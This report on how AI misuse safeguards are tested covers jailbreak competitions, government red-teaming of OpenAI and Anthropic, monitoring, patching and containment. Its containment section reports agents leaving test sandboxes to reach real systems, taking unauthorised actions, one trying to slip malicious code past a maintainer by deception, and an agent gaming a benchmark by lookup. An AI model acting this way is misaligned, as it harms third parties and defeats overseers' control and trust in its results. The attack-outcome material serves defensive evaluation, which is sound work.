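Testers paid by the hour earn the same whether or not they break the safeguard, so they may stop trying once the obvious attacks fail, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. Paying for each success gives them a reason to continue, but it also draws them towards easy targets. They may submit twenty variants of one attack, which inflates the number of successes, and neglect the requests that matter most.

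The 2025 competition had a $171,800 prize pool and rewarded contestants for their total number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Almost 2,000 people took part, so the average prize was about $86 per person, or less than $3 per successful attack. A working attack could be worth far more to a criminal, so most contestants probably tried less hard than a determined attacker would. A large bonus for a universal jailbreak in the most dangerous domain would reduce this bias.

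OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI's testers, who would otherwise have lost time opening new accounts. Without bans, the safeguards look weaker than they are against real users, whose accounts OpenAI can close. Evaluators can partly correct for this by recording how often the monitoring flags testers while they develop an attack. Towards the end of AISI's testing, developing a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full moderation system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch someone who tried to develop one.

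Suppose that developing an attack sets off 200 flags and the company bans an account after ten. The attacker then needs about 20 accounts, and the company may notice that they belong to the same person.

But someone who copies a finished attack may set off few or no flags. An attacker can also practise on another model whose developer doesn't ban anyone. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A test with bans therefore makes a safeguard look too strong if testers have to develop every attack on the protected system.

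### When to stop

Evaluators should decide before the test when it will end. If they stop at the first universal jailbreak, a safeguard with one flaw looks the same as one with fifty. If they stop when the developer feels reassured, they will tend to stop after a period with few successful attacks, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. Testing for a fixed number of hours avoids both problems, if testers continue after a success. If the developer changes the safeguards partway through, evaluators should treat the new version as a new system and begin the full number of hours again.

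The result should account for testers who find nothing. Suppose ten testers get 40 hours each. Four find their first jailbreak after 3, 9, 15 and 30 hours, and six find none. The successful testers needed about 14 hours on average, but that figure alone would make the safeguard look much too weak, because it leaves out the 240 hours the others spent. Together, the ten testers spent 297 hours and found four first jailbreaks, or about 74 hours for each. More than half the testers would have needed over 40 hours, and the test can't show how much longer.

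### A competition with almost 2,000 attackers

Gray Swan ran the 2025 competition from 8 March to 6 April, with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the sponsors. Contestants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools, in 44 simulated settings. They tried to make the agents leak confidential data, adopt harmful aims, produce prohibited content or take prohibited actions. They did not know which of 22 models they were attacking. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, including repeated successes against every model.

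Those totals give a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The organisers instead counted successes per user session and got 12.7%. That rate was 5.7% when contestants attacked the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read. The direct attacks are closer to misuse by a user, but many of the rules contestants tried to make the agents break were much less serious than a ban on helping with weapons.

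The judging may have inflated the number of successes. Automated judges ruled first, and human experts from AISI could review appeals. Contestants had reason to appeal wrongly rejected attacks but not wrongly accepted ones, so appeals would mostly correct wrongful rejections.

Afterwards the organisers used a stricter automated judge to select 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks made the models break 20% to 60% of the rules tested. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition. (This appears to be the competition that the Singapore Consensus mentions, although the contestants attacked 22 systems, not 19.)

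Gray Swan now holds such competitions regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model developed by Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all on instructions hidden in outside material. The attacks Gray Swan used to test Astra for OpenAI's system card come from two of these rounds.

### What AISI and CAISI found at OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

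AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Depending on the flaw, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies or retrained its classifiers. Because AISI tested the complete product, it also found configurations in which harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. A test of the classifiers alone could have missed these flaws.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent for a different danger, that an outsider might turn the agent against its user. It found two new flaws and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. If CAISI had stopped when the flaws looked harmless, the product would have seemed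 much safer than it was. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found flaws before and after release, and Anthropic patched some of them. One universal jailbreak revealed a more general weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The institutes also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using that result to improve its safeguards.

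The detailed accounts of this work come from the two companies. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, confirm the collaboration but refer to the companies' posts for the findings. None of the four documents gives the time AISI's attacks took at the beginning and at the end. OpenAI reports that AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards substantially stronger by the end. That is plausible, since the late attacks needed sophisticated techniques, but outsiders can't tell how much stronger they became.

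AISI has since added new partners, and in May 2026 it announced an agreement with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. But its access still depends on the developers. In September 2026, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither Anthropic nor AISI said their cooperation had ended.

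### How long AISI needs to break a system

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. It calls a jailbreak universal if the jailbreak works across a range of malicious requests, which is less exact than FAR.AI's cut-off of 75%. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards, so the attacks caused little of the "jailbreak tax", the loss of accuracy that earlier research had found.

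AISI also measured how long its experts needed. Two other sources give times for its red team: *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk by the team's head, and *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 carried by The Indian Express.

| System attacked | Type of request | Expert time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two systems released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
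| Later of the two systems | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026 | Hacking advice | About 6 hours | The Indian Express |

The first two rows are the basis for AISI's finding that the effort needed rose about 40-fold in six months. The newspaper didn't report whether the attack in the last row was universal, so the time in that row may not be comparable with the others.

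Developers' safeguards vary widely in how hard they are to break. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributes this mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences and which of its systems get the best defences. FAR.AI found a similar gap using automated attacks in July 2026.

The type of request matters because companies often build a safeguard for only one danger. A classifier for biological misuse does nothing to stop fraud. AISI says that a safeguard may be easier to build where there are few legitimate uses to protect. Even within one category, AISI found requests that a system answered without any jailbreak.

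Attackers quickly got past the safeguards on models with open weights, whose trained refusals are easy to remove. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI warns that letting customers retrain a model through an API, or use it without some of the safeguards, can also create weaknesses.

More capable models were slightly harder to break on average, but not reliably so. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the differences in robustness. But the number of models was small. If AISI used the 19 models on which the organisers tried the best attacks, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.7. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate relationship, but they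 give no reason to assume that a more capable model will be safer.

A recent OpenAI release is an example of capability improving while safeguards weaken. In AISI's simulation of a well-defended company network, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours to reach its target, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards, so these times measure only capability. But OpenAI said it had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the new models, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse.

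### Limits of time to first jailbreak

Hours of expert effort are easy to understand and compare with an attacker's resources. But AISI's 40-fold difference appears to rest on one expert's time for each system, and luck matters a lot with so few attempts. If an expert needs seven hours on average and has the same chance of success in each further hour of work, there is a 5% chance that the attack succeeds within about 22 minutes and a 5% chance that it takes more than 21 hours.

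On the same assumption, if one expert breaks one system in ten minutes and another system takes one expert seven hours, that is reasonable evidence that the second is harder to break. But the second system's true average time could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600 times the first's. With ten experts per system and average times of ten minutes and seven hours, the range would shrink to about 17 to 100 times.

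Few organisations have teams that can do this work, and the teams differ in skill. If one team breaks a company's model in four hours and another breaks a rival's in twelve, the first team may be more skilled. To check this, both teams could first attack the same reference system. If that takes them two hours and six hours, the difference in skill largely explains the difference in their results on the companies' models. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it doesn't estimate how much longer.

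The time also depends on which attacks are already public. In AISI's ten-minute test, the expert only had to find and apply a known attack. If nobody had published it, the same system might have taken hours to break. Evaluators can separate out this effect by running all the known attacks first and then timing the search for a new one. OpenAI does something similar when it tests new models, including Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier testing.

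Automation can also reduce the human time needed to break a safeguard, even when the safeguard hasn't changed. The Indian Express describes AISI testers using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave them instructions for a biological weapon. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A result of "six hours" is therefore hard to interpret unless evaluators also report the number of requests and the computing cost.

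A short time also doesn't show how much the attacker gained, since the answers may be wrong or, as AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes, too hard for a novice to use. The Frontier Model Forum has released a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*, but it covers only cybersecurity safeguards. In other domains, evaluators still have to judge for themselves what an attack makes possible.

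Once someone shares a jailbreak, other people can use it with almost no time spent searching. Evaluators who are concerned about novices should therefore also give novices the finished attack and measure how many get usable answers. If an attack took an expert seven hours to find but nine out of ten novices succeed with it within half an hour, the safeguard delays only the first attacker by seven hours. If most novices fail because the attack needs constant adjustment, the safeguard still offers some protection after the attack becomes public, at least until someone packages it in a form that novices can use.

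## Testing access controls, monitoring, patching and containment

An attacker who needs 20 accounts to develop one jailbreak faces a serious obstacle if each new account takes a week to get, but almost none if it takes five minutes. That time depends on the sign-up process, so testers can't measure it by sending harmful prompts to the model. Monitoring and repairs also depend on people and procedures outside the model, so each needs its own test.

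### Bans and identity checks

A test of account bans should measure how much time and money a banned user needs to get back in. A developer can ban ten testers, give each a fixed budget and two weeks, and record when each has a working account with the same access as before. The developer and testers should agree beforehand which identities and payment methods are allowed, so that nobody breaks the law or uses a stranger's identity. If a tester fails to get back in, the developer records the time as "more than two weeks".

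How long the new account lasts also matters. Suppose a tester needs two days and $40 to get a new account after a ban, and the developer bans that account three days later. An attack that uses up 20 accounts then costs $800. Opening the accounts takes 40 days if the attacker does it one at a time, but only two if the attacker can open all 20 at once. Some testers should therefore try to open several accounts at once, which also tests whether the developer notices that they belong to one person.

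Strict checks delay people the developer banned by mistake, so evaluators should also measure how long those people take to regain access.

A test with human testers may overstate the effort needed to get around a ban if software can do the work. AISI's RepliBench, which measures whether AI agents could copy themselves and obtain resources, includes a task in which an agent must get past a simple identity check. A developer could repeat the ban test with agents to see how much human labour they save.

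### Vetted-access programmes

A programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue removes most refusals for the people it admits, so its safety depends heavily on whom it admits. Evaluators should measure the share of unsuitable applicants who get in. They can do this by writing fictitious applications that the programme should reject and mixing them with real ones, without telling the staff who decide on admissions.

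NTI's framework for biological tools separates the criteria for who counts as a legitimate user from the practices for verifying users, and a test should cover both. Testers should send in some applicants who lie about who they are and others who tell the truth but have no good reason to need the tool. If the programme admits the liars, its verification is weak, and if it admits the truthful applicants, its criteria are too loose and better identity checks won't help.

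Small tests give imprecise estimates. If staff admit 3 of 60 unsuitable applicants, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. Evaluators also need to measure the share of suitable applicants whom the programme rejects.

### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Vetting protects a tool only if rejected applicants can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. ProteinMPNN proposes protein sequences for a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates protein structures. The third tool designs molecules, and the team did not name it because its owner keeps the code private.

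Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the full paper or only its abstract. It had no internet access. The team tested one function of each rebuilt tool and expressed its score as a percentage of the original tool's score. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
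| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (invalid) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |
| Average cost per attempt, all agents and conditions | $13 | $19 | $31 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's result for RFdiffusion3 is invalid because its program looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones. A score above 100% shows only that an agent's tool did better on the function tested, not that it is a better tool overall. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but its refusal offers little protection because anyone can download Kimi K3, which scored 92% on ProteinMPNN.

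The near-perfect scores in the first column are weaker evidence against access controls than they seem. The molecule tool was the only private one and the simplest of the three. Its score is the share of generated molecules that are chemically valid, which is necessary for a useful tool but not sufficient. The other two tools are public, so the agents may have remembered them from training. An automated judge found signs of this in 17 of 24 ProteinMPNN attempts and in 3 of 24 for the molecule tool. A real attacker would also have to find the tools' training data, which the team supplied.

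The agents' failures on RFdiffusion3 aren't very reassuring either, because the agents may have lacked computing time more than skill. The tool's original training code scored 0% when the team ran it for the same 12 hours. Publishing only an abstract also gave limited protection, since the agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with the abstract and 92.2% with the paper.

A developer who plans to restrict a tool could run a similar test before publishing anything about it. The developer would first decide what performance counts as a successful copy, then give an agent the planned paper and measure the cost of reaching that performance. Running the test with and without the training data would show how much protection comes from keeping the data private.

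Agents may also get round restrictions on an existing tool, a risk that the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists alongside copying. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (2026), Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues found that software barriers meant to stop agents from operating biological tools for non-experts were ineffective against current agents.

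### Misuse monitoring

Evaluators can test monitoring by planting cases of misuse in real traffic and measuring how many the developer catches and how quickly. They follow scripts based on realistic misuse, some carried out in one conversation and some spread over several days and accounts. In some cases, they should use a ready-made jailbreak instead of developing their own. The developer's reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, and some cases should begin at night or on a weekend, when fewer staff are working.

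Suppose the monitoring flags 32 of 40 planted cases, but only 18 of those alerts lead staff to suspend the account before the tester gets the harmful help. The developer detected 80% of the misuse but prevented only 45%. Evaluators should time the alert and the human response separately, since a better classifier won't help if alerts sit in a queue for two days. They also need to count false alarms, because these lengthen the queue.

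OpenAI has published results from a test of its improved system for monitoring its own agents. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the test simulated the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. However, OpenAI improved the system after the incident, so its engineers knew what it had to detect.

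A real case in September is better evidence in that respect. The monitoring flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But this is only one case, and a company can't report the delay for incidents it never noticed. Tests with planted incidents avoid this problem because the evaluators know about every incident. Outsiders can run such tests too. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

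### Patching and the disclosure of flaws

For patching, evaluators should measure the time from report to fix and the share of variants of the reported jailbreak that still work afterwards. Timing should begin when the outsider sends the report, since a report can sit unread for weeks. Evaluators can write the variants beforehand and keep them from the developer. If the original jailbreak stops working but 12 of 30 variants still succeed, the fix has left much of the weakness in place. Evaluators should also check that the fix doesn't block harmless requests, and repeat the test on later versions in case the flaw returns.

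Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports include how often a flaw produces the unwanted output. Without that figure, a developer can mistake luck for a successful fix. If an attack works 10% of the time, 20 attempts in a row will all fail about 12% of the time, even if nobody has fixed anything.

In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally reports it privately, gives the company time to fix it and then publishes. This practice is known as vulnerability disclosure, and in September 2025 AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) examined how to adapt it to AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they advised developers to define clearly what counts as a bypass, deal with weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting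 outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

They also warned that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they advised developers to have mature security management first, because those without it may mishandle the reports.

AISI and the NCSC left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used, and how companies should cooperate on attacks that work on several companies' models. Both questions affect how a developer should measure patching. A severe flaw needs a shorter deadline than a minor one, and a fix by one company leaves the others exposed if nobody tells them about the attack.

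*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that among frontier developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic provided concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper had sent xAI a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. An average fix time calculated only from accepted reports would leave out cases like his.

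Confidentiality agreements also keep outsiders from measuring how well developers patch flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks forbid participants to discuss their findings without consent, and Anthropic's rule covers even flaws it has fixed. Anthropic's more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit findings without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

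Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Testing a fix on withheld variants of a jailbreak could help settle the disagreement for a particular system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, alert all affected companies and publish how long fixes take for each model. Gleave has a professional interest in how such a system works because he heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. However, published repair times would make it easier to check both his criticisms and the companies' claims.

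### Why open-weight models need different tests

Bans, monitoring and patches don't work on downloaded copies of a model, and users can remove the safeguards in its weights by retraining it. Before release, evaluators therefore have to measure how hard it is to restore a dangerous ability.

AISI's second study of October 2026 did this for data filtering, the removal of dangerous training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used the design of ESM-2, a family of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins.

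The filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. The team measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations by correlating predicted and actual rankings. Between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196. With viral proteins filtered out, it rose by only 0.071. For other proteins, it rose by 0.231 with the filter and 0.232 without it.

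But further training on the missing data restored the lost performance. The most expensive ability to restore was predicting hidden parts of viral protein sequences, which took $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest model and about $14 to $15 for the 650-million-parameter model. The cost might become substantial for much larger models, but the study doesn't show how large they would have to be.

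The team could tell when performance had fully returned because it had trained an unfiltered model of each size for comparison. Earlier research on Evo 2, a genome model, showed that retraining improved some abilities, but it lacked such a comparison, so nobody knew how much of the lost performance had returned. Evaluators should also report results separately for different kinds of virus. One family accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences, so an average can hide families that the filter barely affected.

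The dollar figures exclude the work of finding and preparing the data, though most relevant protein data is public. There may be cheaper methods than the one the team tried for someone who already has the data. The tests also measure general performance on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

Costs in dollars are easier to interpret than numbers of training steps. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on filtered data that withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous biology, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

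Restricting the data itself may therefore be more useful. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the data, the models mostly did not make up for the loss by learning from the remaining families. Access to data also matters when agents rebuild a tool from a paper. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* regards filtering and refusals as less robust against powerful coding agents than some other measures, but still recommends them as part of a layered defence.

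### Containing the agents under test

Evaluators often turn off a model's filters and give it hacking tools to find out what it can do. They then rely on containment, the measures meant to keep an agent's actions within the test. In 2026 containment failed at several organisations, and agents reached real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the failure at AISI. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* discusses cases at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* describes changes at both companies.

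| Case | Unchecked assumption | What changed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal cyber test, July | The isolation software had no flaw that agents could exploit | OpenAI extended its monitoring of training, evaluations and internal use | The Tribune |
| OpenAI, test with Irregular | The environment had no internet access | Irregular fixed it, notified those affected and worked on rechecking its environments | SC Media |
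| Anthropic, tests in outside environments | Agents could reach only simulated systems | Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 runs and later turned off live web access in internal evaluations | SC Media, TechCentral.ie |
| AISI, cyber test, July | Open internet access was still an acceptable risk with newer models | AISI tightened network controls and added live monitoring | AISI |
| OpenAI, isolated environment, September | The network settings blocked internet access | OpenAI paused training and replaced the live web with a stored copy | TechCentral.ie |

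Irregular found that a single fault in one test scenario caused the cases its customers had disclosed, so one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers. Anthropic found three cases in its review of 141,000 runs, and two of the affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. The 141,000 runs include some in which no agent tried to leave, so three in 141,000 isn't the failure rate of containment.

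AISI's case was different because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and they did not break out of their sandbox, the sealed test environment. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

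Before the incident, AISI had published a benchmark for sandbox escapes and had used frontier models to look for configuration errors in its research platform. Such tests can show whether an agent can get through a barrier, but not what it will do with access it already has. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some tasks incorrectly, so that agents believed they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when the intended solution was available.

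The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until the morning of 28 July, about three days later. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nine of the ten runs were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers don't give a reliable rate for either model, because some agents found and reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online. Evaluators would have to remove such traces between runs to measure a rate.

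Before each evaluation, testers can run a harmless program that attempts forbidden connections from inside the environment, and check that every attempt fails and raises an alarm. They should repeat this after any change to the settings. They can also place decoy systems of their own outside the boundary, have their strongest agents try to reach them, and measure how long staff take to notice and stop the agents. SC Media's commentary recommends recording each run's configuration, so that if a fault emerges months later, the evaluator can tell customers which results it affected.

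OpenAI tested its new restrictions by instructing its most powerful models to get past them. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI contributed fixes to several widely used open-source projects. OpenAI reported that its monitoring caught every attempt to bypass security, but acknowledged that stronger models might find new flaws. Developers therefore need to repeat such tests with each more capable model.

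AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations. Its staff now have to justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default. Real attackers have the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. A stored copy of the web could restore some realism without letting the model reach anyone outside.

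## From test results to a release decision

Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one system's biology safeguards. Whether the developer should release the model also depends on how many attackers would put in that much time, how much the model would then help them, and how much harm they could do. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which AISI helped to write, uses these factors to convert the red team's hours into expected harm per year. The developer then compares that figure with a limit set in advance.

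Clymer and colleagues consider a safeguard effective if evading it takes so much effort that most attackers give up, so the method doesn't require an unbreakable one. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* likewise assumes that attackers can jailbreak current models, and discusses how a company could still offer a dangerous model.

### From hours to a curve

Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm. Each member of the red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. Clymer and colleagues call this plot a safeguard evasion cost curve.

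When a tester gets each answer matters as well as the total time. Suppose two testers each take about 40 hours to get 20 answers. One finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours and then gets all the answers almost immediately, while the other gets one answer every two hours. If the real task requires 150 answers, the universal jailbreak would still take about 40 hours, but working request by request would take 300.

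The grading rules also affect the curve. In the main version of the test, testers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and see its score. A novice gets no such feedback and may lose weeks to a wrong answer. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but only until the testers learn the right answers, which they will if the testing goes on for months.

The developer switches off bans in the main test, as OpenAI did for AISI's testers, but tells testers when they would have lost their accounts. A separate test measures how long it takes to regain access after a ban, and experts adjust that time for methods that testers can't legally try. The developer then adds the adjusted time to a tester's total for each account the tester would have lost. If regaining access takes three hours and a tester would have lost 20 accounts, the developer adds 60 hours.

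The developer also changes its patching schedule for the test, from the usual 24 hours to every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day because the practical work takes up the rest of the time, but a tester has no practical work to do and could otherwise get through the whole list before the next patch. If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer can write variants of one jailbreak and give them to several testers to get more evidence of how well patching works.

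### From the curve to expected harm

The developer next needs to know how much the extra hours reduce the number of successful attacks. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with an uplift model, which has two main parts. The time-cost curve gives an attacker's chance of success after a given number of hours. The willingness-to-pay distribution describes how many hours different attackers will work before giving up.

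The expected harm per year is:

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the average damage from a success. The function *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends *t* hours, and *f(t)* is the probability density of the time people spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts.

The developer calculates R without the model, with an unprotected version of it, and with the safeguards on. Threat experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long people persist, and their chances of succeeding without the model. They use capability tests to estimate the chances of succeeding with the unprotected version.

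The red team's curve shows how much the safeguards delay an attacker. Suppose someone using the unprotected model has a 10% chance of success after 200 hours, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 100 hours. With safeguards, that person reaches a 10% chance after 300 hours.

The uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R without the model. The paper's formula for risk without the model appears to contain a misprint, because it uses the success curve for the unprotected model. Anyone who copied it would calculate that releasing a safeguarded model lowers the risk.

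### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year 100 people attempt a certain attack. Anyone who spends enough hours on it succeeds, and everyone else fails. The time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 300 hours, so about 37% would spend more than 300 hours and 5% more than 900.

The attack takes 2,000 hours unaided. With an unprotected model, it takes 600 hours and requires 150 answers from the model. With safeguards, each jailbreak yields three answers before the developer patches it, so the attacker needs 50 jailbreaks. Each jailbreak takes six hours, including the time lost to bans, so the 50 jailbreaks add 300 hours and bring the total to 900.

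The expected number of successes is 100 × e^(−hours ÷ 300).

| Situation | Hours needed | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| Unprotected model | 600 | 13.5 |
| Model with safeguards | 900 | 5.0 |
| Same safeguards, but a universal jailbreak is circulating | 600 | 13.5 |

The unprotected model adds about 13.4 successes a year and the safeguarded one about 4.9, so the safeguards remove about 64% of the added risk.

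Whether that is enough depends on the limit. Suppose the developer sets the limit, as in the safety case, at the risk from a less capable model without safeguards. If that model reduced the task to 1,200 hours, attackers would succeed about 1.8 times a year, or 1.7 more than with no model. The safeguarded model adds 4.9 successes, so the developer shouldn't release it in this form. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to add 600 hours instead of 300. Alternatively, the developer could vet users. If vetting kept out 65 of the 100 attackers, the other 35 would add about 1.7 successes.

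The last row shows what happens if somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can use and the developer can't block. Evasion then takes almost no time, and the expected number of successes returns to about 13.5.

A jailbreak that each attacker has to find alone can be nearly as bad if it keeps working. If finding it takes seven hours, the attack takes 607 hours, with 13.2 expected successes. If novices need 20 times as long to find it, the expected number of successes falls to 8.5. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from patching, which forces the attacker to start again 50 times. A developer that measured only the time to the first jailbreak would miss the effect of patching.

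Using the average evasion time can also understate the risk. Suppose half the attackers need no extra time and the other half need 600 hours. The average is still 300 hours, but the expected number of successes is 7.7 instead of 5.0. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the evasion time as a distribution.

### The safety case, claim by claim

Besides the calculation, the safety case has to include the developer's arguments that the test was realistic, that the estimates are cautious and that the safeguards will continue to work. The top claim, C0, is that the safeguarded model doesn't raise the risk above the limit. The table lists the claims that support C0, using Clymer and colleagues' numbering, with a judgement of how strong each one is.

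| Claim | Evidence the imaginary developer offers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of capability tests | Weak, because experts may overlook a route |
| C2.1: The developer will correct a deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise | Its own written policy | Weak, because a company can break or change its policy |
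| C2.2.1.2: The test requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgement | Moderate |
| C2.2.1.3: The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the real ones | Only the patching schedule differs | Strong, if someone checks the configuration |
| C2.2.1.4: Testers are more skilled than novices, and have the resources and motivation they need | Hiring criteria, large payments for success, no shares in the company | Fairly strong |
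| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves the same way in tests and in real use | An argument that it has neither the motive nor the ability to deceive testers | Weaker now than in 2025 |
| C2.2.2: The estimate of time lost to bans is cautious | A separate ban test and expert adjustment | Moderate |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model doesn't understate current risk | Expert judgement | Weakest |
| C2.2.4: The model doesn't understate the risk over the next month if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations and expert judgement | Weak |
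| C2.3: The forecast risk is below the limit | The calculation | Sound, if the other claims hold |
| C3: The safeguards will stay in place or improve | The developer's policies, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them | Moderate |

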